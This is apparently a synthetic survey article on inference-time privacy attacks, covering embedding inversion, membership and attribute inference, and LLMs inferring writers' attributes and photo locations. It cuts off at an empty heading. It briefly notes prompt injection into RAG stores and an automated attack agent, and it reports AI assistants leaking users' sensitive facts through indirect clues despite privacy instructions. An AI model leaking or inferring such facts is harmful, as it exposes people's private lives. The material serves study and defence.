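# Inference-time privacy attacks: inferring private attributes and reconstructing inputs from embeddings

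## What these attacks observe, and how they are classified

Inference-time privacy attacks are ways of learning confidential information from a machine-learning model that is already in use. Developers first train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until it performs well on example data. People then use the model on new inputs, a stage called inference time. The attacker studies what the model produces at this stage, such as an answer, a list of probabilities or a vector stored in a database, and tries to work out something that nobody meant to disclose. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, concentrated on leakage at inference time because they judged it the most likely scenario for publicly available models.

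In this field, "inference" can mean running the model, as in "inference time", or a deduction the attacker makes, as in "attribute inference" and "membership inference".

### Embeddings and the systems that store them

An encoder, usually written φ, is a model that turns an input x, such as a paragraph or a photograph, into a fixed-length list of numbers φ(x), called the embedding of x. The embedding typically has several hundred to a few thousand entries, however long the input is. Developers train encoders so that inputs with similar content get nearby embeddings. For example, a good encoder places "shortness of breath at night" and "wakes up gasping" close together even though they share no words.

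The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. Dividing by the vectors' lengths leaves only the effect of direction and keeps the result between −1 and 1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and score 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 0 means the vectors are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are.

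Suppose a clinic wants its doctors to be able to search old patient notes by meaning. It buys access to an outside vendor's encoder, computes an embedding for every note and stores the embeddings in a vector database, which finds the entries most similar to a given vector. When a doctor types a question q, the system computes the embedding φ(q) and fetches the few notes d with the highest cos(φ(q), φ(d)). It then passes the text of those notes to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The clinic has also trained its own model on past records to predict whether a discharged patient will soon be back in hospital.

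The search works only because each vector keeps much of its note's content, so a table of vectors can be sensitive even though nobody can read a vector by eye.

### Seven attacks on one clinic

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. An outsider might use it to find out whether the readmission model was trained on the record of a patient called Anna. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that membership alone can be sensitive, for instance when the data come from a study of a rare disease. The same question arises for documents stored in a RAG system. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested an attack in which the attacker sends part of a document to the system and measures how closely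 the reply resembles the whole document. If the document is in the store, the system will probably retrieve it and the reply will follow its wording. If it is not, the language model has to rely on general knowledge and the resemblance is weaker.

Property inference reveals facts about the training data as a whole. A competitor might use it to learn what fraction of the clinic's records mention opioid addiction without learning anything about any particular patient.

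Attribute inference means deducing an undisclosed fact about one person, for example that Anna has diabetes. The attacker may combine the readmission model's output with details already known about her, use clues in messages she has written, or predict the fact directly from the embedding of her note.

In model inversion, the attacker recovers features of the training data from a model's outputs. For example, an attacker who searches for the input with the highest predicted chance of readmission gets a profile of the clinic's typical high-risk patient. Vassilev and colleagues describe such results as class representatives, which resemble the training data without directly reproducing it.

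Embedding inversion means reconstructing an input from its embedding. The attacker has obtained the vector for Anna's note and wants the note.

Model extraction is copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. The attacker sends many inputs to the readmission model, or to the vendor's encoder, and fits a copy to the outputs. The attacker can also practise embedding inversion on a copied encoder.

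Poisoning means inserting or altering training data, a pretrained model or stored documents to make a system behave as the attacker wants. Attackers mainly use it to corrupt a system, but they can also use it to make private facts easier to infer.

Researchers do not use these names consistently. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 200 papers and collects the contradictions. Some researchers treat membership inference as a kind of model inversion, while others regard it as a special case of attribute inference. Some use "property inference" for what others call "attribute inference", and "model inversion" means something different for tables of personal data than it does in computer vision. Wu and colleagues prefer to keep attribute inference and model inversion separate. Readers who see one of these labels in a paper's title therefore need to check what the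 attacker actually recovered.

### Four questions that describe an attack

Four questions describe an attack more precisely than its name does: whose secret is at risk, what the attacker observes, what access the attacker has, and what the attacker already knows.

The secret may be a training record, an input that a user has just submitted, a document in a store, or the model itself. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that exploit the explanations some models give for their predictions, recommends naming three parties separately: the caller who queries the system, the person whose data are at stake, and the adversary. At the clinic, a doctor queries the system, the data are Anna's, and the adversary may be a contractor who once copied a backup. Describing that case as an attack by "a user" would misidentify where the system is vulnerable.

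What the attacker observes ranges from a yes or no, through a list of probabilities or generated text, to an embedding or a hidden state (a vector that the model computes between its layers). Some of these reveal much more than others. In an experiment by Milli and colleagues that Oksuz and colleagues discuss, the attacker copied an image classifier without seeing its parameters. Reaching 95 per cent accuracy took 1,000 queries when the service returned only labels, but ten when it also returned gradients, which show how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

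Researchers commonly describe access as black-box, white-box or grey-box. Jegorova and colleagues define black-box access as controlling the input and seeing the output, and white-box access as full access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. Grey-box access falls in between, such as seeing the outputs of intermediate layers. Vassilev and colleagues use the same terms for how much the attacker knows, so a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system. The two usages usually agree, but they differ in cases that matter for embeddings. Someone who holds a stolen copy of the clinic's vectors may be unable to query the encoder yet know exactly which public encoder the clinic used, so neither definition of "black-box" fits them well.

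Prior knowledge includes other texts of the same kind, general statistics about the population, and text–embedding pairs, meaning known texts together with the vectors that the attacked encoder gives them. It has to be subtracted before anyone can say what an attack achieved. If most patients at a diabetes clinic have diabetes, then guessing that Anna has it requires no model at all. Oksuz and colleagues put the principle as a difference, which for attacks on explanations reads:

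Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is the success of attacker A, o is the model's prediction, e is the explanation, K is the attacker's prior knowledge, and Q is the number of queries allowed. Only the explanation changes between the two terms. Replacing e with an embedding gives the corresponding test for a leaked vector, which measures how much better the attacker does with the vector than without it. Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies change several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the success is due to the new signal.

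### Where the standard classifications put each attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive models, which sort or score their inputs, by the attacker's goal. Under privacy they list data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference and model extraction. They cover attribute inference and model inversion within data reconstruction, without separate headings. Model extraction harms the company that owns the model and need not affect any individual. Vassilev and colleagues explain that they include it because machine learning researchers have tended to use "privacy" for secrets about the model as well as secrets about people, where traditional security specialists would say "confidentiality".

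MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques that a US non-profit maintains for security teams, groups these attacks by the route through which information leaves. It lists membership inference, model inversion and model extraction under one technique, "Exfiltration via AI Inference API". An API is the interface through which other programs query a model. *ATLAS* also grades each entry by the strength of the evidence. Membership inference and model inversion are graded "Feasible", which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define as shown to work in a research or academic setting. Model extraction has the higher grade "Realized".

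*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, compared its own list of attacks with both schemes and reported that MITRE's omitted attribute inference and property inference. This no longer fully holds for property inference, because MITRE's 2026 entry on membership also covers "global characteristics" of the training set. Attribute inference still has no entry of its own.

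For their survey, Oksuz and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and sorted 25 studies into extraction, membership inference and model inversion. They concede that extraction, strictly speaking, targets the model's confidentiality, but they include it partly because an attacker can use a copied model in the other attacks. They treat attribute inference as partial inversion because the attacker recovers one hidden feature of a record rather than the whole record.

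| Attack | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE | Oksuz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Separate class | Separate entry | Separate family |
| Property inference | Separate class | Within the membership entry | Outside the three families |
| Attribute inference | Within data reconstruction | No separate entry | Partial inversion |
| Model inversion | Within data reconstruction | Separate entry | Separate family |
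| Model extraction | Separate class | Separate entry | Separate family |
| Embedding inversion | No entry | Outside the definition of inversion | Outside the scope, though inversion may target users' inputs |

The classification in the last row of the table fits poorly. MITRE defines inversion as reconstructing a model's training data by exploiting the confidence scores that its interface returns. In embedding inversion, the attacker works from a vector rather than confidence scores, and recovers an input rather than training data. The vendor may have finished training the clinic's encoder years before a doctor wrote Anna's note, in which case the encoder's parameters contain no trace of her. Her note is still exposed because the clinic passed it through the encoder and stored the resulting vector.

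MITRE's catalogue does cover the theft itself, with an entry for stealing information by ordinary hacking, and it lists vector databases among the places an intruder may move to inside a network. A security team could use it to describe how the table of vectors was stolen. But the definition of inversion would not lead the team to ask whether the thief can turn the vectors back into notes.

The wording in NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) is looser. Its introduction to privacy attacks describes reconstruction as recovering a user's record "or other sensitive input data" from access to a trained model, which could be read broadly to include embedding inversion. However, its glossary restricts data reconstruction to a model's training data.

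Their separate chapter on generative AI comes closer, though it does not mention embedding inversion by name. It lists the knowledge base of a RAG application as a possible target of privacy attacks, and its diagram of RAG includes a vector database. But the attacks it describes on the knowledge base all go through the language model. An attacker may ask the model to repeat the documents it has retrieved, or plant instructions in a web page or email that the model will later read. The attack most similar to embedding inversion in the chapter is prompt stealing, in which an attacker reconstructs the prompt used to generate an image. This also recovers a user's input, but it works from the finished image rather than an embedding.

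So the chapter identifies the right asset to protect but omits one way to reach it. This omission matters in practice because the defences that Vassilev and colleagues list against the other routes, such as filtering the language model's inputs, checking its outputs and monitoring for suspicious users, do not stop someone who has copied the vectors and never queries the model. Oksuz and colleagues note that inversion may target private inputs submitted at inference time, a distinction the other two schemes lack, but they study leaks through explanations, not embeddings.

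At least one industry catalogue names the threat. *Embedding inversion and membership inference on the vector store*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns that an attacker can turn stored vectors back into their source text, or probe them to learn whether particular confidential information is present.

Attribute inference raises a similar difficulty. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as extracting a sensitive attribute of the training set. Makhlouf and colleagues, writing about language models, distinguish memorisation, where a model reproduces something from its training data, from inference, where it derives a fact from the text in front of it. They classify attribute inference entirely as inference. A language model can estimate Anna's age from her messages without having seen her name before, so deleting her from its training data would not prevent the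 estimate.

### How researchers score a reconstruction

Papers on inversion commonly use a few scores to compare the reconstructed text with the original. The strictest is exact match, the share of reconstructions that are identical to the original.

BLEU, which comes from the evaluation of machine translation, measures the overlap of short word sequences:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the reconstruction that also appear in the original, counting each sequence at most as many times as it appears in the original. The brevity penalty, BP, is e^(1 − r/c) if the reconstruction, with c words, is shorter than the original, with r words. Otherwise it is 1. Many papers multiply the final score by 100.

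Token F1 compares the tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model works with) in the reconstruction and the original, ignoring their order. If precision P is the share of reconstructed tokens that appear in the original, and recall R is the share of original tokens that the attacker recovered, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). ROUGE-L combines precision and recall in the same way but counts only the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

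These can diverge widely. For example, suppose the original note is "patient reports chest pain after missing insulin dose" and each word is one token.

| Reconstruction | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient reports chest pain after missing aspirin dose | No | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| after missing insulin dose patient reports chest pain | No | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

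The upper reconstruction names the wrong drug and so hides that the patient is probably diabetic. The lower one reveals everything, but both BLEU and ROUGE-L rank it lower. These scores measure similarity of wording, which is only a rough guide to the harm done. For clinical notes, the number of names, dates and diagnoses the attacker got right is more informative, where a paper reports it.

Attribute inference needs a different measure because the attacker usually produces a ranked list of guesses. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the true answer is among the first k guesses. It means little unless the number of possible answers is also reported. With ten equally likely diagnoses, for example, random guessing already achieves a top-3 accuracy of 30 per cent.

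### Differential privacy

One formal guarantee comes up in almost every discussion of defences. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Someone who sees the result therefore cannot learn much about whether Anna's record was included, and no later computation on the result can weaken this guarantee.

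The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. Vassilev and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which makes the factor roughly 330 million and guarantees almost no protection in the worst case. Because worst-case analysis often overstates the real leakage, Vassilev and colleagues recommend also testing a system with actual attacks.

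Differential privacy by definition limits membership inference and data reconstruction. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model, and several papers report that it failed to stop property inference. It also covers only the data that go into the randomised algorithm. If the vendor trains the clinic's encoder with differential privacy, this protects the people in the vendor's training data but not a note that the clinic embeds afterwards.

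## Inferring attributes of people in the training data

In the oldest form of attribute inference, the attacker has almost all of a person's record and uses a model trained on such records to fill in the missing field. The attacker runs the model on the record once with each possible value of that field and compares the outputs with the person's known outcome. The best guess is a value that is common in the population and makes the known outcome likely.

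Let k stand for the known fields, y for the known outcome and v for a candidate value. Bayes' rule gives

Pr[v | k, y] ∝ Pr[v | k] × Pr[y | v, k]

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor, the prior, is how common v is among people with the same known fields. The second, the likelihood, is how probable the outcome would be if v were correct, and the attacker estimates it from the model.

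Suppose the attacker knows everything in Anna's record except whether she has diabetes, and knows that she was soon readmitted to hospital. Twenty per cent of patients like her have diabetes. The clinic's model predicts a 60 per cent chance of readmission if the attacker enters "diabetes" and 10 per cent otherwise. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for diabetes and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for no diabetes, so the probability that Anna has diabetes rises from 20 per cent to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60 per cent. The calculation would be the same if the clinic had never trained its model on Anna's record, and most of the later dispute about these attacks is about that fact.

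### The warfarin and survey studies

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues were the first to attack a machine-learning model in this way. Their model predicted a patient's stable dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous in the wrong amount, from age, height, weight, race, other medication and variants of two genes. They fitted it to 2,644 patients from an international dataset and held back another 853. The attacker could query the model, knew the patient's actual dose and background, and tried to infer the gene variant. Because the model returned a single dose, they calculated the likelihood from its typical error, so a variant scored lower the further its predicted dose was from the real one. They used the overall frequency of each value as the prior, treating the fields as independent.

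The attack identified a patient's variant of the gene VKORC1 correctly 58 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for always guessing the most common variant. A model built specifically to predict the variant was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack. For the other gene, CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the purpose-built model beat the 75 per cent accuracy of always guessing the most common variant. On VKORC1, the attack was about three percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients left out of it, and a gap remained on average when the researchers redrew the split 100 times.

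They called their attack "model inversion", which helps explain the confusion of names that Wu and colleagues describe.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, studied decision trees, which use a series of questions about a record to reach a prediction. Users of BigML, a commercial service, had published two trees built from surveys. In one survey, 332 people said how they liked their steak and whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The other, with 16,127 usable responses, asked about happiness in marriage and pornographic films. The researchers tried to recover the answers on infidelity and pornography.

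Anyone who downloaded a tree could see how many training records had followed each path through it. The white-box attack kept the paths that fitted a person's known answers and weighted each by its share of the training records. Every "yes" guess was correct in both surveys, but the attack found only 21 per cent (about a dozen) of the people who had admitted cheating and under 1 per cent of those who had watched pornography. Without the counts, 14 per cent of the "yes" guesses were wrong in the steak survey and 61 per cent in the larger one. When the researchers trained new trees on half the data, the white-box attack was far less precise for people in the other half.

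The same paper contains an early case of model inversion in the stricter sense. Starting from a blank image, the researchers adjusted the pixels to maximise a face-recognition model's confidence that the image showed a particular person. With the simplest of three models, online workers shown the resulting images picked the right person from a line-up more than 80 per cent of the time. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, count this as the first such algorithm, but explain that on deep networks it tends to produce meaningless patterns that still score highly.

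### The imputation objection

Statisticians have long used imputation to fill gaps in surveys, predicting the missing answers from the others. An attacker can do the same without attacking a model. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, give the example of an attack that predicts the sex of construction workers with 98 per cent accuracy. If 98 per cent of construction workers are men, the attacker can reach that accuracy by answering "male" every time, without learning anything private about anyone.

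A fair test therefore needs an imputation baseline, which is the accuracy an attacker could reach with the same background knowledge but no access to the model. Suppose an attack infers the right diagnosis for 82 per cent of patients and imputation does so for 81 per cent. Access to the model then adds only one percentage point. A weaker baseline would exaggerate this gain. If 60 per cent of patients have the most common diagnosis, comparing the attack with always guessing that diagnosis would make the gain look like 22 points.

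Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested the published attacks this way. They trained neural networks on 50,000 Texas hospital records and, separately, on 50,000 US census records. They compared each attack with another neural network that imputed the hidden field without access to the model. When the hidden field was race in the census data, imputation was right 82 per cent of the time. Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, had proposed an attack that uses the model's confidence scores and had outperformed the 2014 method. It was right 6 per cent of the time because it does not account for how common each value is. Jayaraman and Evans built the best attack themselves by multiplying the model's confidence by the imputed probability. It was right 83 per cent of the time, one percentage point more than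 imputation.

Average accuracy may be the wrong measure, though, because an attacker often wants only a few confident hits. Jayaraman and Evans therefore used each method to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training data, 28 per cent of whom were Hispanic. They also introduced a white-box attack that uses the activity of individual neurons. The attacker takes some records of known ethnicity, labels them all "Hispanic", and finds the ten neurons that respond most strongly when the label is true. The attacker then scores other records by the activity of those neurons.

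The table shows how many of the 100 picks were correct, depending on how many complete records from the same population the attacker already had. Both attacks combine the model's signal with imputation.

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the differences are within the margin of error. With 50, imputation is worse than picking at random, while the white-box attack is right half the time. An attacker who knows little about the population can evidently use the model to make up for that.

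Even the attacker with 5,000 records gained information about some patients. In an average run, the white-box attack gave high scores to about 76 patients whom imputation had rated as unlikely to be Hispanic, and about 39 of them were Hispanic. A model can therefore expose some people even when the attack's overall gain is close to zero.

### Learning about a population and learning about a record

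Jayaraman and Evans then removed those roughly 39 exposed patients from the training data and retrained the model. This should have protected them if the model had been leaking their individual records, but about 23 remained exposed, and about 11 patients who had been safe became exposed. The model had learned how ethnicity generally relates to the other fields, and that pattern applied to these patients whether or not their own records were included.

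Two different things can therefore make an attack succeed. Let S be its success rate, and let an outsider be someone from the same population whose record was not used for training. Then

S(member, with model) − S(without model) = [S(member, with model) − S(outsider, with model)] + [S(outsider, with model) − S(without model)]

The first bracket is record leakage, which exists only because a person's data was used in training, and the second is population inference, which affects people whose data was not used just as much.

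In the warfarin study, the attack beat guessing the most common variant by 22 points, about three from record leakage and 19 from population inference. Better imputation might have achieved some of those 19 without the model, since the patient's other known fields may also help predict the gene. Francis and Wagner count only the three points and conclude that Fredrikson and colleagues misjudged the privacy risk. That is a little harsh, because the 2014 paper did report the three-point gap as a leak specific to the training patients. The decision trees are a clearer case of record leakage, because the white-box attack did much worse on people outside the training data.

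Researchers disagree about whether population inference violates privacy. Francis and Wagner hold that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of someone who is not in it. Jayaraman and Evans agree that releasing a model adds no risk when the underlying statistics are already public, but often they are not, and then the model lets the attacker infer things they otherwise could not. A patient whose diagnosis becomes known suffers the same harm whether it was inferred from population statistics or leaked from the training data.

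The two positions suit different decisions. Someone deciding whether to contribute a record needs to know the record leakage, because that is all they can prevent by withholding the record. A hospital deciding whether to release a model should also count the leakage that withholding a record would not prevent.

Differential privacy limits only the first bracket, because its guarantee compares training with and without one person's record. Jayaraman and Evans trained their hospital model with ε = 1, a fairly strict setting. The white-box attack's picks were then correct 49 per cent of the time among training patients and 48 per cent among patients outside the training data. But an attacker with 50 records did 22 points better with this model than without it. On the census data, differential privacy left the model's accuracy at 86 per cent and made the attack slightly more precise.

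In the warfarin study, the noise that weakened the attack also made the predicted doses worse. With ε at 1 or below, the attack was at most about five points better than guessing the most common VKORC1 variant. But in simulated clinical trials, models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other serious harm by up to 26 per cent compared with giving every patient the same starting dose. The attacker exploited the same link between gene and dose that the doctors needed, so the noise could not hide it from the attacker alone.

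### Replies to the objection

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) object in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* that imputation looks strong only if the attacker has records that closely match the training data, which they consider unrealistic. They also argue that averaging over everyone hides groups on whom the attack works well. Their attacker finds such groups by querying the model with each possible value of the hidden field and measuring how much its confidence changes. A large change suggests that the field and the outcome are strongly correlated in that group. When they strengthened this correlation among women in census data and weakened it among men, the attack worked better on women and worse on men. Attacks aimed at the most exposed groups were substantially more accurate than untargeted ones and needed far fewer queries.

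This is a good argument against relying on averages, but it does not restore the claim that the attacks expose individual records. A correlation within a group is still a fact about a population, if a smaller one, and it would expose a member of the group who had contributed nothing. (An attacker who can poison the training data may be able to strengthen the correlation deliberately.)

Francis and Wagner take the other side of the debate but reach a similar view of averages. They make the baseline harder to beat by letting it use any prediction method and all the original data except the target's record. But they give an attack credit even if it is right about only a small fraction of people. In their tests on moderately anonymised data, more than 25 per cent of the attacks that counted as safe under the earlier approach counted as risky under this measure.

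They illustrate the problem with an attack that the US Census Bureau ran on its own 2010 results. The attack predicted people's race and ethnicity from their age, sex and census block, and a bureau official cited its success as proof that the published tables were highly vulnerable. Francis showed in 2022 that assigning everyone the majority group of their block worked better. The bureau's researchers then looked only at people outside their block's majority group. They could still predict race or ethnicity with 95 per cent precision, but for just 0.3 per cent of the population. So the original attack's success came mostly from imputation, although a small group may have been at real risk.

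### Measurements in 2025 and 2026

*DeSIA* (2025), a paper on attacks against published statistics, calls the problem "the imputation issue". Researchers now often build the control into the experiment. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), a study of synthetic data (artificial records meant to imitate real ones), counts an attribute as leaked only if the attacker infers it better from the synthetic records than from other real records of the same kind.

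*Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) instead isolates record leakage by comparing the attacker's success against the target model with its success against a model that has the same design and settings but was trained on different data. Both models learn the general patterns, so consistently higher success against the target suggests that the target has memorised its training records.

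In May 2026, Makhlouf and colleagues published an ablation study of large language models, which varied one factor at a time and tested attribute inference separately from leakage of training records. In the attribute-inference test, models profiled the writers of 525 synthetic texts, a task that involves no training records. To measure record leakage, the researchers gave GPT-J-6B, an open model, a blank email header 5,000 times and collected the addresses it produced. Because language models readily invent plausible addresses, they counted only those that appear in the emails the model was trained on. They found an average of 374 distinct real addresses per run.

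Running such attacks no longer takes a specialist. In *InferPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that plans and carries out inference attacks on machine-learning services without human help. Using GPT-4o, a 2024 model well behind current ones, it completed every task across 20 target services and came close to expert performance. They intend it for service providers, auditors and regulators who lack the expertise to test a model, but with the same automation, attackers wouldn't need that expertise either.

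## Inferring attributes from what a person has written or posted

An attacker can use the clinic's readmission model only with records like those it was trained on, but can use a general-purpose language model with almost anything a person has written. The attacker collects someone's posts, puts them in a prompt and asks for the writer's age, city or income. The model is the attacker's tool rather than the target, and it need not have been trained on the person's posts.

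*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4 inferred Melbourne, where this traffic manoeuvre is particularly common. Dialect, local prices, a university deadline or a child's first day at school can reveal other facts in the same way.

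Bayes' rule applies here as it did to the readmission model, with the text taking the place of the known outcome. Suppose one forum member in a hundred lives in Melbourne, and that people there mention hook turns 1,000 times as often as everyone else. The probability that a member who mentions one lives in Melbourne is 1,000/(1,000 + 99), or 91 per cent. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but it shows why one unusual phrase can outweigh a low starting probability. Even with such a strong clue, the inference is wrong about one time in eleven, for instance when the writer has moved away.

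### The PersonalReddit study

Staab and colleagues were the first to measure this ability broadly. They sampled 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, from forums likely to contain personal details. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and labelling eight attributes wherever they could infer them, and did this themselves instead of hiring annotators to protect the profiles' owners. They could see each forum's name, which sometimes revealed a city, and could use a search engine for harder cases.

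Nine models received only the comments and gave three ranked guesses for each attribute. The best, GPT-4, got 85.5 per cent of the labels right with its first guess and 95.2 per cent within three. Staab and colleagues estimated that using models cost a hundredth as much as using human labellers and took one 240th of the time. They also checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

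| Attribute | Labels scored | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

These percentages measure agreement with the annotators, because nobody asked the Reddit users themselves. If a user had lied about their age and both the annotator and GPT-4 gave the false age, GPT-4's guess counted as correct.

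The model's 85.5 per cent accuracy also covers only part of what an attacker would want to know. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, and the annotators were confident enough to score 1,066 of them, about a quarter. These were the facts that a careful human reader could work out. The rest had no reliable label, so the model's wrong guesses about them did not lower its accuracy.

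These accuracies should also be compared with the imputation baseline from the previous section. Sex and relationship status make up 42 per cent of the scored labels and have only a few possible answers. A coin toss would get the writer's sex right about half the time, and always answering "male" would do better if men wrote most of the profiles. Always naming the same city would almost never be right, so the 86.2 per cent for location is stronger evidence of inference from the text than the 97.8 per cent for sex.

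### Successor datasets

Staab and colleagues never released the profiles, so other researchers have had to build substitutes. *SPARC* (2026), which extends the question to transcribed speech, calls this a central challenge for the field. The most common substitute is SynthPAI, a set of comments written by language models playing invented people. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes it as 300 users, more than 7,800 comments and 700 labelled attributes, with the explicit clues removed.

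*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three attack methods on SynthPAI, all using the 2024 model GPT-4o. The simplest, the single prompt of Staab and colleagues, scored highest, at 88.7 per cent. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the same model and the same kind of prompt on SynthPAI but measured 70.6 per cent. Part of the gap probably comes from scoring, because Khan and colleagues accept an age range that contains the true age, or a correct place that is less specific than the label.

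Khan and colleagues also ran tests on 93,591 comments by 208 real Reddit users. These users had tagged their own accounts with their age and sex, so the tests did not rely on annotators' guesses. After the researchers removed comments that stated the answer directly, the single prompt still succeeded in 92 per cent of cases. Their own method scored lower, at 85 per cent, but it traces each guess back to particular posts, typically only about 3 per cent of what the person had written. From those posts alone, GPT-4o could infer the attribute 52 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent for the same number of random posts. Someone who wanted to hide an attribute might therefore need to change only a few posts, provided they could find them.

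### Clues that an assistant adds

People increasingly let AI assistants write for them, and an assistant may have personal information that the recipient shouldn't see. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants the stored memories of fictional users, including records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as an illness, a religion or money trouble. The assistants answered routine messages about hotels, travel or meals. A separate language model played the recipient and guessed the fact from the reply. For example, a reply that asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast suggests diabetes without mentioning it.

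The assistants left such clues even when instructed to protect privacy. GPT-6.1-Sol never stated the sensitive fact, but the recipient's top three guesses included it in 25 per cent of cases. For Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, the figure was about 16 per cent. These figures are already corrected for lucky guesses, because Huang and colleagues subtracted the rate at which the recipient named the fact when it was not in the assistant's memory. However, they counted a case as a leak if any of five sampled replies gave the fact away, so a single reply would leak less often.

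### Guesses without evidence

A model that is usually right when a text contains a clue may also answer confidently when the text contains none. *DAIQ* (2025) tests for this with questions written to reveal nothing about the person asking, so the only correct response is to decline to guess. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, documents models misjudging a writer's age, with poorly calibrated confidence and explanations that did not correct the error.

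Such mistakes limit what an attacker can do with a single profile, because the model gives fluent explanations for both right and wrong guesses, which makes them hard to tell apart. But wrong guesses can still cause harm, for example when an employer wrongly concludes that an applicant is pregnant and turns her down.

### Photographs

Models can draw similar conclusions from pictures. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California to resemble what people post, including staged selfies and pictures of homes. With three guesses, GPT-5 placed 22 per cent of them within 564 metres, the radius within which California law treats a location as precise. Excluding the Claude models, which seldom gave a usable answer, reasoning models were about twice as accurate as 268 untrained people. Accuracy was lower on more private pictures, with first guesses 11 percentage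 points less accurate for pictures of homes than for pictures of people in public places.

Street scenes are easier to locate. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) tested models on 500 dashboard-camera images from 18 European cities. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40 per cent of them within 500 metres and 74 per cent within ten kilometres. Naming the same city every time would be right for about one image in 18. GPT-5.2 placed only 11 per cent within 500 metres.

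In *Not Where You Think* (2026), half of Gemini-3-Flash's guesses were within about nine kilometres of the right place, but a minority were so far off that the average error was 521 kilometres.

Some older benchmarks understated the risk from models that anyone can use. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, found that 98 per cent of the test images in one large street-view collection came from photographers who had also supplied training images, so a specialised system could score well by recognising a photographer's camera and habits. When they split the images so that no photographer appeared in both sets, the leading system's accuracy at naming the country fell from 73 to 47 per cent. Removing the same number of images at random hardly changed the results. After the split by photographer, the general-purpose models Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, which use no such reference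 images, rose to first and second place.

Jin and colleagues also built a defence that uses a model to find the parts of a picture that reveal its location, repaints them and checks the result. It cut the share of images Gemini could place within 500 metres of their true location from 40 to 15 per cent, but Gemini still placed 36 per cent of the edited images within ten kilometres. A single request to an image editor, GPT-Image-2, was nearly as effective, reducing the share placed within 500 metres to 17 per cent.

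*The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) extends the tests to collections of one person's photographs, and *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) extends them to everyday videos.

### Linking accounts to people

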